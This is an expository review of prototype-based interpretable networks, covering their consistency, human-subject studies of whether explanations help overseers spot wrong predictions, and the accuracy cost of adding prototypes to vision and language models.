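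One prototype can also match different things in different photographs. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, for how red and how striped a patch is, and a prototype at (2, 2) comes from a red, striped patch. A plain red head at (2, 1) and a brown striped wing at (1, 2) are each at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype, so ProtoPNet gives both a score of about 0.7. An overseer who saw only the red, striped patch would probably not expect either match.

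Schlinge and colleagues looked for this kind of mixing in ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. Their bird photographs came with body-part positions, so they could record which parts fell inside each prototype's highlighted region. Agreement between photographs was low for all three networks. A prototype that seemed to stand for one thing in a single photograph typically covered several across the test set.

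PIP-Net did slightly better than the others, but much worse than in its original paper, which checked only the ten closest training patches for each prototype. Looking only at the examples that most strongly activate a sparse autoencoder's direction can mislead people in the same way.

These results may understate how good the networks can be. Schlinge and colleagues used the same settings for all three to compare them, and accuracy on the fine-grained data sets was roughly five to ten points below the published figures. They present their results as a test of whether the networks remain interpretable when training conditions are not ideal. Most people who train such a network on their own data will also be working in less than ideal conditions.

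Mixed prototypes also make categories harder to correct. Some systems let people remove bad prototypes or rate them for retraining, but Elhadri and colleagues point out that this works only if each prototype stands for one thing. If a prototype matches both beaks and branches, deleting it to stop the network from relying on branches also removes some of the network's evidence about beaks.

### Showing more patches and separating features

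The simplest way to address the problem of mixing is to show several patches for each prototype, as a method called ProtoConcepts does. In the example with two numbers, an overseer who saw the plain red head next to the brown striped wing could tell that neither redness nor stripes are essential. Elhadri and colleagues compare the ProtoConcepts display for a brown thrasher, a North American songbird, with one that shows single patches. The extra patches make the visual pattern clearer, but the overseer still has to guess what they have in common.

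LucidPPN, a newer network, separates colour from shape and texture, so an overseer can see how much of a match is due to colour, but it does not separate shape from texture. A vision-language model could describe each match in words, but Elhadri and colleagues warn that the description would show only what that second model detects in the patch.

They consider controlled changes more faithful. For example, an overseer could recolour the woodpecker's head and see whether the prototype still matches. Such changes test the network itself, and would also have exposed the reliance on compression if someone had thought to vary it.

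### Training for consistency

PIP-Net trains the network to assign an image patch to the same prototype after changes such as a shift in colour. This should favour prototypes that stand for recognisable parts over ones that depend on lighting or image quality.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, compared PIP-Net with three other networks, including their own, ProtoFM. They used FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds for which the exact position of every beak, eye, foot, tail and wing is known. Consistency, scored from 0 to 1, measures whether each prototype keeps to the same body part. Target sensitivity, scored on the same scale, measures whether the explanation picks out the parts that distinguish one species from another.

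| Network | Consistency | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| ProtoViT | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| ProtoFM | 0.65 | 0.99 |

PIP-Net's prototypes were perfectly consistent, and it identified 99% of the birds correctly, but its explanations failed completely to pick out the parts that set the species apart. An overseer could easily name each prototype but still not learn how the network distinguishes the species. ProtoViT's explanations usually picked out the right parts, but its prototypes moved between parts.

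Turbé and colleagues adapted some of these measures themselves, and their own network, ProtoFM, has the best balance of consistency and faithfulness, so an independent comparison would be useful. But PIP-Net's result doesn't depend on who designed ProtoFM, and it shows that people can't judge faithfulness from consistency alone.

### Starting from a pretrained vision model

Turbé and colleagues built ProtoFM on a large vision model that others had trained on a huge collection of images. They leave that model unchanged and train only a small added component of about a million parameters, which contains the prototypes. Training encourages this component to give a patch the same prototype in two altered copies of a photograph, and to give the same prototype to patches that the pretrained model represents similarly.

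Removing the first term lowered consistency on the artificial birds from 0.65 to 0.41, and removing the second lowered it to 0.37. The way the pretrained model groups patches evidently helps produce prototypes that people can recognise.

Turbé and colleagues also had people look at the prototypes from real bird photographs. For each of 77 prototypes, they took 50 random photographs in which the prototype contributed to the prediction, and calculated the share that fitted the most common category. The average was 86%, so about seven of the 50 photographs for an average prototype did not fit its category. For 17 prototypes, all 50 did. This is better evidence of consistency than a page of top examples, because the photographs were a random sample and not the strongest matches.

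One prototype responded to text in the photographs, such as signatures. Turbé and colleagues identify it as a possible unwanted bias, which is the kind of discovery that supporters of prototypes hope for. Removing the text and checking whether the predicted species changes would show how much the text matters. Another prototype, which fitted the category "human" in 82% of its photographs, deserves the same check because a person in the photograph is not part of the bird.

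The study shows that people can usually name what a prototype's photographs have in common, but it can't show that the network responds to the same thing. If people had sorted matches from the networks trained on compressed photographs, they might have put every patch in the category "head", giving the prototype a score of 100%, even though compression was decisive.

### Faults in the newer networks

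These fixes left some problems unsolved. Chen and colleagues suggested removing prototypes that match the background. Schlinge and colleagues tried this on the bird photographs and removed about 5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, but the highlighted regions of the rest covered about as much background as before. PIP-Net performed best overall in their evaluation, but its highlighted regions covered more background than ProtoPNet's.

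Displays also leave out much of the calculation. According to Turbé and colleagues, most show only three or four prototypes, which often account for less than half of the predicted class's score. ProtoViT used an average of 504 prototypes on the artificial birds. The prototypes that aren't shown can decide the outcome, as PRISM's residual can. Turbé and colleagues recommend printing the share of the score that the displayed prototypes explain, which would at least warn overseers when the display leaves out most of the score.

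Elhadri and colleagues report that retraining the same network can produce different prototypes, because training involves chance. An overseer who had approved every prototype would therefore have to review the new set after each retraining, even if the data and the network's design had not changed.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a new design gives better explanations. Elhadri and colleagues say the best test is to have experts use the explanations for real tasks, but few researchers do this because it is expensive. In their review, they found no work on the obstacles to safe practical use, such as the risk that misleading feedback from people will corrupt a network's prototypes.

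## Whether people can use prototype explanations

Even an imperfect explanation could help an overseer if it looked less convincing whenever the model was wrong. To test this, researchers have to give people explanations and a task that uses them. In the recipe experiment, people sorted recipes more accurately with prototypes than with lists of common ingredients, but all the clusters were sensible, so the experiment didn't test whether prototypes help people notice a bad one. Most later studies use neural networks that classify photographs, and some include photographs that the network gets wrong.

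*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total. (The first author is Sunnie Kim, not the Kim behind the Bayesian Case Model.) Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

Each study tested one of four kinds of explanation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree have built-in prototypes, while GradCAM and BagNet provide heatmaps, which colour the regions of a photograph that count towards a class. GradCAM produces its heatmaps post hoc, but BagNet adds up its heatmaps to make predictions. In the prototype studies, all the photographs showed birds, and Kim and colleagues hid the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also left out most of the numbers. A full ProtoPNet explanation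 has ten prototypes with source photographs, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights, but participants mainly saw pairs of matching patches.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In HIVE's agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right. Kim and colleagues report these results for birds:

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) |
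|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

The last column matters most to an overseer, because someone who accepted everything would judge every right prediction correctly. ProtoPNet has the largest difference, but its explanations would not help much in practice. If a network made 1,000 predictions and 800 were right, an overseer at ProtoPNet's rates would accept 586 right predictions and 107 wrong ones, and reject 214 right ones and 93 wrong ones. About 85% of the accepted predictions would be right, compared with 80% before the check, and more than two thirds of the rejected predictions would also be right.

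Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, because people tended to believe predictions whether or not they were right. The GradCAM figures support this, but ProtoPNet's 53.6% is too close to 50% to distinguish bias from guessing, given 50 participants whose answers varied widely. The study also had no group that judged predictions without explanations, because the species' names were hidden and those participants would have had no basis for judging. Without that comparison, the study can't show that the explanations made people accept more wrong predictions.

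Kim and colleagues checked whether ProtoTree's result came from people struggling with decision trees. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly. But when asked to point to the first step they disagreed with in ProtoTree's path, they still did no better than chance at judging its predictions. The difficulty seems to lie in deciding whether a prototype is present in a photograph.

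A newer study found a similar weakness in prototypes extracted from finished networks. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, treat each number in a network's final embeddings, called a channel, as a possible prototype. They show people the five training photographs in which the channel is most active. In an ordinary network those photographs often have little in common, so EPIC rearranges the channels to increase their purity:

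purity = pₖ / ‖p‖

p is the embedding of the patch that activates channel k most strongly, pₖ is its value in that channel, and ‖p‖ is its length. A patch with embedding (2, 2) has a purity of about 0.71 in either channel. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees moves the embedding to about (2.83, 0), so its purity in the first channel becomes 1. EPIC then reverses the rotation in the classifier's weights, so the network's class scores stay the same.

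Borycki and colleagues recruited 60 participants for each of two data sets and asked them whether predictions were right. On ImageNet, participants accepted 63.7% of right predictions and spotted 44.7% of wrong ones. On birds, they accepted 61.1% of right predictions and spotted only 29.4% of wrong ones, so they accepted a larger share of wrong predictions (70.6%) than of right ones. In the example with 1,000 predictions, checking at the bird participants' rates would lower the share of right predictions from 80% before the check to 78% among those accepted.

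Networks tend to confuse species that look alike, so the prototypes of the wrong species may also resemble the bird in the photograph. That would explain why people miss errors, but not why they found wrong predictions more convincing than right ones. The EPIC paper lists a better result for ProtoPNet, with people spotting 46.4% of errors on birds, but that figure is identical to HIVE's. Different people judged the two methods, so the gap is weak evidence that EPIC's explanations are worse.

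### Choosing between explanations

People may find it easier to compare explanations than to judge one in isolation. In HIVE's distinction task, Kim and colleagues showed participants a photograph with four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and asked them to pick the correct one. Participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

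Participants scored 33.8% with ProtoTree. The full tree has 511 forks and takes up to ten steps to reach a species, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Kim and colleagues therefore filled in the path up to the last two forks, and participants decided whether the prototype at each one was present. If participants were equally good at both decisions, they got each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

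All these scores come from photographs that the networks classified correctly. Kim and colleagues also tested the two heatmap methods on the networks' mistakes, and GradCAM's score for birds fell from 71.2% to 26.4%. On the same mistakes, participants named the network's predicted class 53.6% of the time, so they could often identify its answer but couldn't tell that it was wrong. Nobody ran the distinction task with prototypes on misclassified photographs, so ProtoPNet's score of 54.5% might fall similarly on them.

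In the EPIC paper's simpler, two-option version, participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes and tried to identify which one it had predicted. Borycki and colleagues report scores of 56.8% on ImageNet and 55% on birds, compared with 50% for random guessing. The results are statistically significant, but an overseer would gain about one extra correct answer in every 15 to 20 questions.

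A later method, *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), uses generated pictures as prototypes instead of training photographs. It adjusts the instructions to an image generator until the pictures activate one channel as purely as possible. This addresses the privacy problem that Karolczak and Stefanowski raised about showing real records, but the method may fail if a channel responds to something the generator can't produce.

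In the ProDG study, unpaid participants filled in an online questionnaire. In one task, they saw a photograph and two explanations, one generated from classes the network found likely and one from random classes, and chose the one that better matched the photograph. On ImageNet, 73% of their answers were right. The paper does not give the number of participants, but its p-value would be consistent with about 70 answers, or roughly two dozen people answering three questions each.

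The paper reports this score beside EPIC's 57%, but EPIC's participants had a harder choice, because a network's top two classes often look alike, whereas a random class may be unrelated to the photograph. The comparison therefore doesn't show that generated prototypes are clearer.

Borycki and colleagues also asked people which method best reflected the network's decision. The average ranks were 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent (a related method that modifies the network's final layer) and 2.20 for EPIC. According to the paper, ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. These results can't both be right, because the test applies the same threshold to every difference in average rank, and ProDG differs more from EPIC than from InfoDisent.

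### Judging whether two patches match

Participants in HIVE also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching patch in the photograph. For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between these ratings and the network's scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues conclude that ProtoPNet has the same problem, but the evidence for this is weaker. They looked for a negative correlation between rank and rating, presumably because the network's best match has rank 1 and should get the highest rating. The correlation was −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12), and neither was significant. These p-values are consistent with a calculation that used only ten data points, one for each rank. With so few points, even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance.

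Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE does not reflect how these networks classify. HIVE groups the prototypes by class and hides their scores, whereas ProtoPNet adds weighted scores from all its prototypes. They also argue that people use rating scales inconsistently, that rectangles can cover more than the region that matched, and that two prototype networks and one data set are too few.

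Their own study covers six part-prototype networks and photographs of birds, cars, cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. The researchers outlined the exact region that matched a prototype instead of drawing a rectangle around it. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers excluded those who failed hidden check questions. For each question, workers saw two pairs of images, each showing a prototype and the patch it had matched. They chose the pair whose regions were alike, or answered "both" or "neither".

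Over 1,984 of these comparisons, workers judged 43.0% of TesNet's matches and 40.4% of ProtoPNet's to be close. The other four networks scored between 32% and 37%. Davoodi and colleagues took the matches from the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction, so the results don't come from matches the networks barely used.

The wording may have lowered the scores somewhat, because the instructions begin with a request to pick the closer pair, and a worker who read no further would have picked one even when both matched. But the researchers used the same layout to ask whether prototypes marked recognisable parts, and workers approved 95.2% of TesNet's and 89.6% of ProtoTree's. An overseer who reviewed only TesNet's prototypes would therefore approve nearly all of them but could still be puzzled by more than half of the matches.

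Davoodi and colleagues explain that a network can classify well with matches that look wrong because each photograph only has to be closer to the right class's prototype than to any other class's, even if it isn't very close. In one test, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven groups of animals with one prototype per group, although the prototypes looked little like the patches they matched.

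The most recent study, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), reports better matches. Its system uses a large pretrained vision model without changing it. The system compares every patch of a photograph with 1,024 prototypes, selects up to 16 of them for that photograph, and assigns each patch to the nearest of those. Each patch is therefore matched to only one prototype, whereas several prototypes can match the same patch in ProtoPNet.

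In one study, 120 participants looked at a prototype and picked the matching region from four in a new photograph. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, which builds its prototypes on a model trained to link images with text. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly more consistent than the other two methods' prototypes.

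This is good evidence that people can recognise the parts, but it doesn't cover everything the system uses to classify. DisParQ stores how each part varies, such as the type of a wheel, in a separate code. A classifier using DisParQ's output was 12.2 percentage points less accurate without these codes. Someone can therefore match wheels without knowing which type of wheel the classifier relies on. Pardyl and colleagues themselves warn that parts that look coherent may still encode spurious correlations.

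### Predicting what a model will do

Davoodi and colleagues tested whether people could follow the whole decision by showing them the scores that HIVE had hidden. Participants saw the ten prototypes that a photograph activated most strongly. Each had a code number for its class and a confidence level, scaled so that the strongest prototype had 100%. Participants then guessed which class the network had chosen.

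| Network | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

People could have earned most of these scores without looking at the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes have the code number 14, including the strongest, anyone would guess 14 even if the patches were blank. The instructions also told participants that the network bases its decision on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. The experiment shows that people can follow the final sum, but it doesn't test whether they understand the matches that go into it. HIVE's version hid the similarity scores, which forced people to look at the patches but removed information that the network uses.

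Participants also saw only photographs for which the network would have made the same choice with those ten prototypes alone. Just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions about birds met that condition, and only 39% stayed the same even with 100 of its 202 prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues say ProtoPool scored low partly because its classes share prototypes.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, had people predict the failures of a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error from rewards) in a driving game. Their method records situations the trained agent meets, groups them by the agent's main action, and picks one real situation as the prototype for each action, such as braking or turning left. A small added network then chooses actions by comparing the current situation with the prototypes, using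 the same form of similarity score as ProtoPNet.

One group of 25 people saw the prototypes. Another group of 25 read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 scenarios. The car drove safely in ten ordinary scenarios, and the two groups gave similar ratings for these. The other ten had new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all of them. People who had seen the prototypes were more sensitive to these failures, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety.

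This is the most encouraging result for oversight, because the prototypes seem to have helped people anticipate failures. However, every unfamiliar scene in the experiment was also a failure. The prototypes came from ordinary driving, so they may only have helped people notice that a scene was unfamiliar. Participants who rated every such scene unsafe would have done well. Including a few unfamiliar scenes that the car handled safely would have tested whether people had learned anything more specific. The line about millions of simulations may also have made the other group too trusting. Vamshi and Yang describe the difference without giving average ratings or a significance test, so its size is unclear.

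Even a simple warning that a scene is unlike the examples could be valuable to an overseer. It would work best for problems visible in the scene, such as an obstacle on the road, and less well when the model misjudges something that looks ordinary.

### How much accuracy people would give up

At the end of each HIVE study, participants imagined choosing between the model with explanations and a model without any. They gave the lowest accuracy at which they would switch to the unexplained model. Averaged over all 19 studies, including those with heatmaps, they wanted this much extra accuracy:

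| Use | Example | Extra accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | identifying birds for science or teaching | 6.2 |
| Medium risk | recognising groceries at a checkout | 8.2 |
| High risk | interpreting a scene for a self-driving car | 10.9 |

These are large margins considering how little the explanations helped in the tasks. In the earlier example, the explained model made 200 errors in 1,000 predictions. People checking its predictions would have missed 107 of those errors and rejected 214 correct predictions. An unexplained model with 10.9 points more accuracy would make 91 errors without any checking. People who cared only about errors should therefore have been willing to switch to it for a smaller gain in accuracy.

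They may have wanted explanations for other reasons, such as being able to find out later why a car crashed. But they may also have overestimated how much they learned from the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of the method on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average rating was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 after participants saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

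The trade-off question measures what people would choose in an imagined situation. An organisation could reasonably use it to predict whether staff will accept an unexplained system, but would need other evidence to decide whether explanations make the system safer.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested different skills, often against different baselines:

| Study | Participants | Task | Baseline | Result |
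|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, agreement | 50 per method | accept or reject a prediction | 50% by guessing | wrong predictions accepted: ProtoPNet 53.6%, ProtoTree 62.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, distinction | 50 per method | pick the right prediction from four | 25% by guessing | ProtoPNet 54.5%, ProtoTree 33.8% |
| Davoodi and colleagues, matches | online workers, 1,984 comparisons | judge whether a prototype and a patch are alike | other networks | at most 43.0% judged close |
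| Davoodi and colleagues, decisions | online workers, 607 explanations | guess the network's choice from ten scored prototypes | guessing, which varies with the number of classes | 48.8% to 96.0% |
| Borycki and colleagues, EPIC, errors | 60 per data set | accept or reject a prediction | 50% by guessing | wrong predictions spotted: ImageNet 44.7%, birds 29.4% |
| Borycki and colleagues, EPIC, choice | 60 per data set | guess which of two classes the network chose | 50% by guessing | ImageNet 56.8%, birds 55% |
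| Vamshi and Yang | two groups of 25 | predict whether a car will drive safely | a group without explanations | prototypes helped with failures, made little difference otherwise |
| Pardyl and colleagues | 120 | match a prototype to one of four regions | 25% by guessing | DisParQ 69%, PIP-Net 60%, CFM 53% |
| Borycki and colleagues, ProDG | unpaid volunteers | choose between a likely class's explanation and a random one's | 50% by guessing | ImageNet 73% |

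The number of options alone makes some scores hard to compare. A rough correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random:

share who know = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this formula, DisParQ's 69% means that people knew the answer 59% of the time. ProDG's higher score of 73% corresponds to only 46%, because half of all guesses would be right. ProtoPNet's 54.5% in the distinction task becomes 39%, EPIC's 56.8% becomes 14%, and ProtoTree's 33.8% becomes 12%.

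Much of the remaining variation in results comes from differences in what people had to notice. Finding the same part in another photograph takes only ordinary vision. Deciding between two similar species is harder, because their beaks and wings may look almost the same. To catch an error, people also have to avoid being persuaded by an explanation made up of the best matches the network could find for its wrong answer. They did poorly at this in both HIVE and EPIC, which suggests that newer prototypes haven't solved the problem. People did better in the driving study, probably because the failures there came with obvious changes to the road.

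Most of the baselines show only whether an explanation contains some information. An overseer needs to know whether people judge better with the explanation than without it, and only Vamshi and Yang included a group that saw no explanation. A more demanding comparison would give that group the model's confidence score, which takes almost no effort to display. If people caught just as many errors with the score, the prototypes would not be worth the time they take to read. HIVE's ProtoPNet studies took participants 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the heatmap studies.

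Specialists might do better than these participants. An ornithologist who knows that two woodpeckers differ in the colour of the nape could check whether any prototype shows the nape. But that ornithologist could often identify the bird without help, so a fair test would compare specialists who see explanations with specialists who don't. None of the six papers reports such a test, and Kim and colleagues list the lack of domain experts among their study's limitations.

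Spotting a wrong prediction is also a different skill from spotting a wrong category. A network that relies on image compression can classify almost every bird in its test set correctly, so there may be few wrong predictions to catch. Experiments in which people look for planted faults test more directly whether they can spot a wrong category.

### Whether marking the defining features helps

None of the six papers tests feature subspaces. Participants saw patches or whole images, and no experiment, including the recipe experiment, compared the same prototype with and without its defining features marked.

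The closest evidence is other networks' scores on birds, which Borycki and colleagues list beside EPIC's for the two-option task. ProtoPNet, which shows a single patch for each prototype, scored 51.5%. ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches, scored 62.1%, and LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape and texture, scored 67.9%. The scores rise with the amount of help each network gives people in working out which features matter. But the paper marks these figures with the same asterisk as those that match HIVE's, so they probably come from separate experiments. The networks also differ in other ways that could affect the scores.

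Researchers could test feature subspaces directly with the chili cluster from the Bayesian Case Model. One group would see the ingredients of "Generic chili recipe", and another would see the same list with beer, chili powder and tomato marked. Both would then predict whether the model puts new recipes in the cluster. Some of the recipes should share only unmarked ingredients, such as garlic, meat and onion, because the marks should change people's answers about those. To test whether people notice bad marks, researchers could show a third group the list with the wrong ingredients marked, along with several real members of the cluster so that they have enough information to catch the mistake.

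## What prototype explanations cost in accuracy

Participants in the HIVE studies said they would give up a model with explanations only for one that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. Developers of prototype models often report that their models lose little or no accuracy. The significance of these reports for an overseer depends on the comparisons they are based on.

Comparing a prototype network with another interpretable model helps someone who has already decided to use an interpretable model. Comparing it with the same model without prototypes shows how much adding prototypes reduces accuracy, provided nothing else differs. Only a comparison with the best model available shows how much accuracy a hospital or company would give up by insisting on prototypes. A prototype network that classifies 80% of photographs correctly could match its own backbone (the network that computes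 its embeddings) and still be ten percentage points less accurate than a newer network.

### The Bayesian Case Model against LDA

Kim and colleagues tested the Bayesian Case Model on 70 images of each handwritten digit. With a support vector machine as the classifier, it identified about 77% (±3 points) of test digits. LDA with the same type of classifier scored about 76% (±1.7 points) on the full digit collection. Given these margins, the two results are effectively a tie, although LDA had more data. When both methods had the same number of images, the Bayesian Case Model did better. Kim and colleagues think this is partly because a prototype captures which features occur together.

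LDA is nearly the same mixture model without prototypes and feature subspaces, so the experiment suggests that adding them doesn't reduce accuracy. It can't show that the resulting model is competitive with strong classifiers, because both methods misclassify nearly one digit in four.

The design makes high accuracy difficult. Each image has 256 pixels, but the support vector machine receives only ten numbers, the image's weights in the ten clusters. If a cluster mixes 3s and 5s, those numbers may not contain enough information to tell the digits apart. Kim and colleagues do not report training the same classifier directly on the pixels, which would show how much accuracy is lost by reducing each image to ten weights. If that classifier scored 95%, for example, the loss would be 18 points. The comparison with LDA does not show this loss, because LDA reduces the images in the same way.

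### Part-prototype networks on birds and cars

Researchers usually test part-prototype networks on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Turbé and colleagues collected published results for many of these networks, and Schlinge and colleagues retrained three of them under the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Birds, published | Birds, re-run | Cars, published | Cars, re-run |
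|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 82.6 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 67.3 | 88.9 | 83.3 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 74.0 | 88.2 | 85.8 |

The re-runs score between 2 and 18 points lower than the published figures, probably in part because the common conditions did not suit every network. For example, Schlinge and colleagues gave PIP-Net a 7 × 7 grid, although its designers had used 28 × 28. But the published figures may also be too high. The original studies divided the photographs into only a training half and a test half. Schlinge and colleagues set aside a third group for choosing settings, because choosing them on the test photographs tends to inflate the final score. Their results don't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

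Schlinge and colleagues' results also don't show how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes, because they did not train an ordinary network under the same conditions. It might have lost just as much. Turbé and colleagues do list an ordinary classifier, built on a large pretrained vision model called DINOv2, which scores 89.6% on birds, 10.4 points above ProtoPNet's published figure. But DINOv2 is a newer network, so the gap combines any accuracy lost to prototypes with years of progress in image recognition. The gap is relevant to someone choosing between the two systems today, but it isn't evidence that prototypes caused the difference.

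Newer systems allow a cleaner comparison because they add prototypes to a pretrained model without changing it. Researchers can then attach an ordinary linear classifier to the same model and compare the results:

| System | Test | Linear classifier | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoFM | birds | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| ProtoFM | cars | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| ProtoFM | pneumonia on chest X-rays | 88.4 | 86.1 |
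| DisParQ | ImageNet | 83.4% | 83.2% |

The X-ray figures measure how often the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it, not the percentage of correct answers. With prototypes, the model ranks 13.9% of these pairs wrongly, up from 11.6%, an increase of about a fifth. That increase could matter more in a hospital than the 3.3-point loss on birds.

ProtoFM's gain on cars may come from its extra capacity rather than its prototypes. It trains about 1.3 million parameters on top of the pretrained model, more than a single linear layer would add. A fairer baseline would be an added component of the same size without prototypes. The choice of pretrained model can also affect accuracy more than the prototypes do. When Turbé and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a model trained on images and text, ProtoFM's score on birds fell from 86.3% to 77.4%, while its score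 on cars rose to 93.6%.

Pardyl and colleagues report the smallest drop in accuracy, 0.2 points on ImageNet and at most 2.2 points on four more specialised data sets. DisParQ's classifier receives only the prototypes, their positions and the codes for how each part looks, so these must contain nearly all the information it needs.

But people can't read all of that description. A small neural network combines the prototypes and codes before the classifier uses them, and accuracy drops sharply without the codes. A system with recognisable parts and some opaque steps therefore loses little accuracy, but it would lose much more if the classifier could use only the parts.

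Test accuracy can also fall when a network improves. When Schlinge and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's procedure for removing background prototypes, accuracy fell by about one point on both birds and cars. That is within the variation between their runs, but even a real drop would be hard to interpret. If water appears behind a certain duck in both the training and test photographs, a network that uses the water will score better on the test. An overseer might still want the water prototype removed, and would need photographs with different backgrounds to tell whether removing it improved the network.

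### PRISM against ordinary language models

Ley and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much prototypes reduce a language model's performance. They trained PRISM and ordinary language models with the same backbone, training schedule and amount of text, then compared them on perplexity and on the average score from seven multiple-choice tests of reading, science and common sense.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better:

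perplexity = exp(average of −log(probability of the actual next token))

A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. All the models in the table had trained on 10 billion tokens. FineWeb and Nemotron are collections of text, mostly from the web.

| Parameters and training text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Average score, ordinary | Average score, PRISM |
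|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| 350 million, FineWeb | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| 760 million, FineWeb | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89 | 48.95 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67 | 47.32 |

PRISM has a higher perplexity than the ordinary model in every pair and a lower average score in four of the five. Ley and colleagues summarise this as PRISM surpassing the ordinary models or staying within 2.5 points of them. The loss is larger as a share of the models' margin over guessing. Guessing would score about 36, because three of the tests have two options per question and the others usually have four. The ordinary model trained on Nemotron scores about 14 points above that, and PRISM loses 2.35 of those points, or about a sixth.

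PRISM with 760 million parameters has a higher perplexity and a lower average score than the ordinary model with 350 million. At the larger size, adding prototypes therefore worsened both measures by more than going from 350 million to 760 million parameters had improved them.

More training text can make up the difference. On Nemotron, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to overtake the ordinary model trained on 10 billion, reaching a perplexity of 15.26 and an average score of 49.75. Ley and colleagues did not train the ordinary model on 50 billion tokens, but it would presumably have improved too.

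The PRISM model that tied at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb differed from the smaller FineWeb models in its settings as well as its size. It came from what Ley and colleagues call "a later stronger run", with 16,384 prototypes and 32 active at a time, while the smaller models had 8,192 prototypes and 256 active. The improvement could come from the new settings, the larger size or both, so the tie doesn't show that the cost disappears as models grow. The result on Nemotron counts against size alone, because the model there is just as large and has the biggest gap in average score of the five pairs.

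These accuracy losses must come from the extra training terms, which affect the whole network, or from chance differences between runs. They don't come from forcing predictions through prototypes, because PRISM's residual adds back whatever its prototypes miss.

Ley and colleagues also report that, without the controller that corrects its answers, PRISM averaged 40.58 on four of the tests, compared with 40.35 for the ordinary model. With the controller, PRISM averaged 43.30, but the ordinary model did not have one, so the larger lead may not come from the prototypes.

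The cost in computing is small. At the largest size, prototypes add 1.7% to the number of parameters and slow training by 2.7%.

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. The largest has the same dimensions as the biggest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Frontier models are far larger and train on far more text. Even one trillion tokens would be 100 times as much as the matched pairs were trained on. The 1.6-billion-parameter models score only about 30% on the harder of two science tests, where guessing gives about 25%. Prototypes can't visibly damage an ability that a model barely has, so these results give little evidence of how much prototypes would reduce the accuracy of a model that can write software or prove theorems.

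### Whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists

Rudin rejects the idea that interpretability must cost accuracy. She argues that for many problems a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, and that such a large and varied collection is likely to include some that people can understand. Researchers call the collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It consists of every model f that satisfies

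L(f) ≤ L* + ε

where L(f) is the model's loss, L* is the lowest loss of any model under consideration, and ε is how much extra loss one is willing to accept.

Ley and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify PRISM, and their experiment with children's stories supports it. Adding the training terms that pull prototypes towards real text changed them from arbitrary directions into vectors close to that text. It also raised the cross-entropy from 1.2435 to 1.2513, which lowers the probability of the correct token by less than 1%. Turbé and colleagues found a similarly small loss in ProtoFM. The training term that aligns its prototypes with the pretrained model made them much more consistent and lowered accuracy on artificial birds by only 0.2 points.

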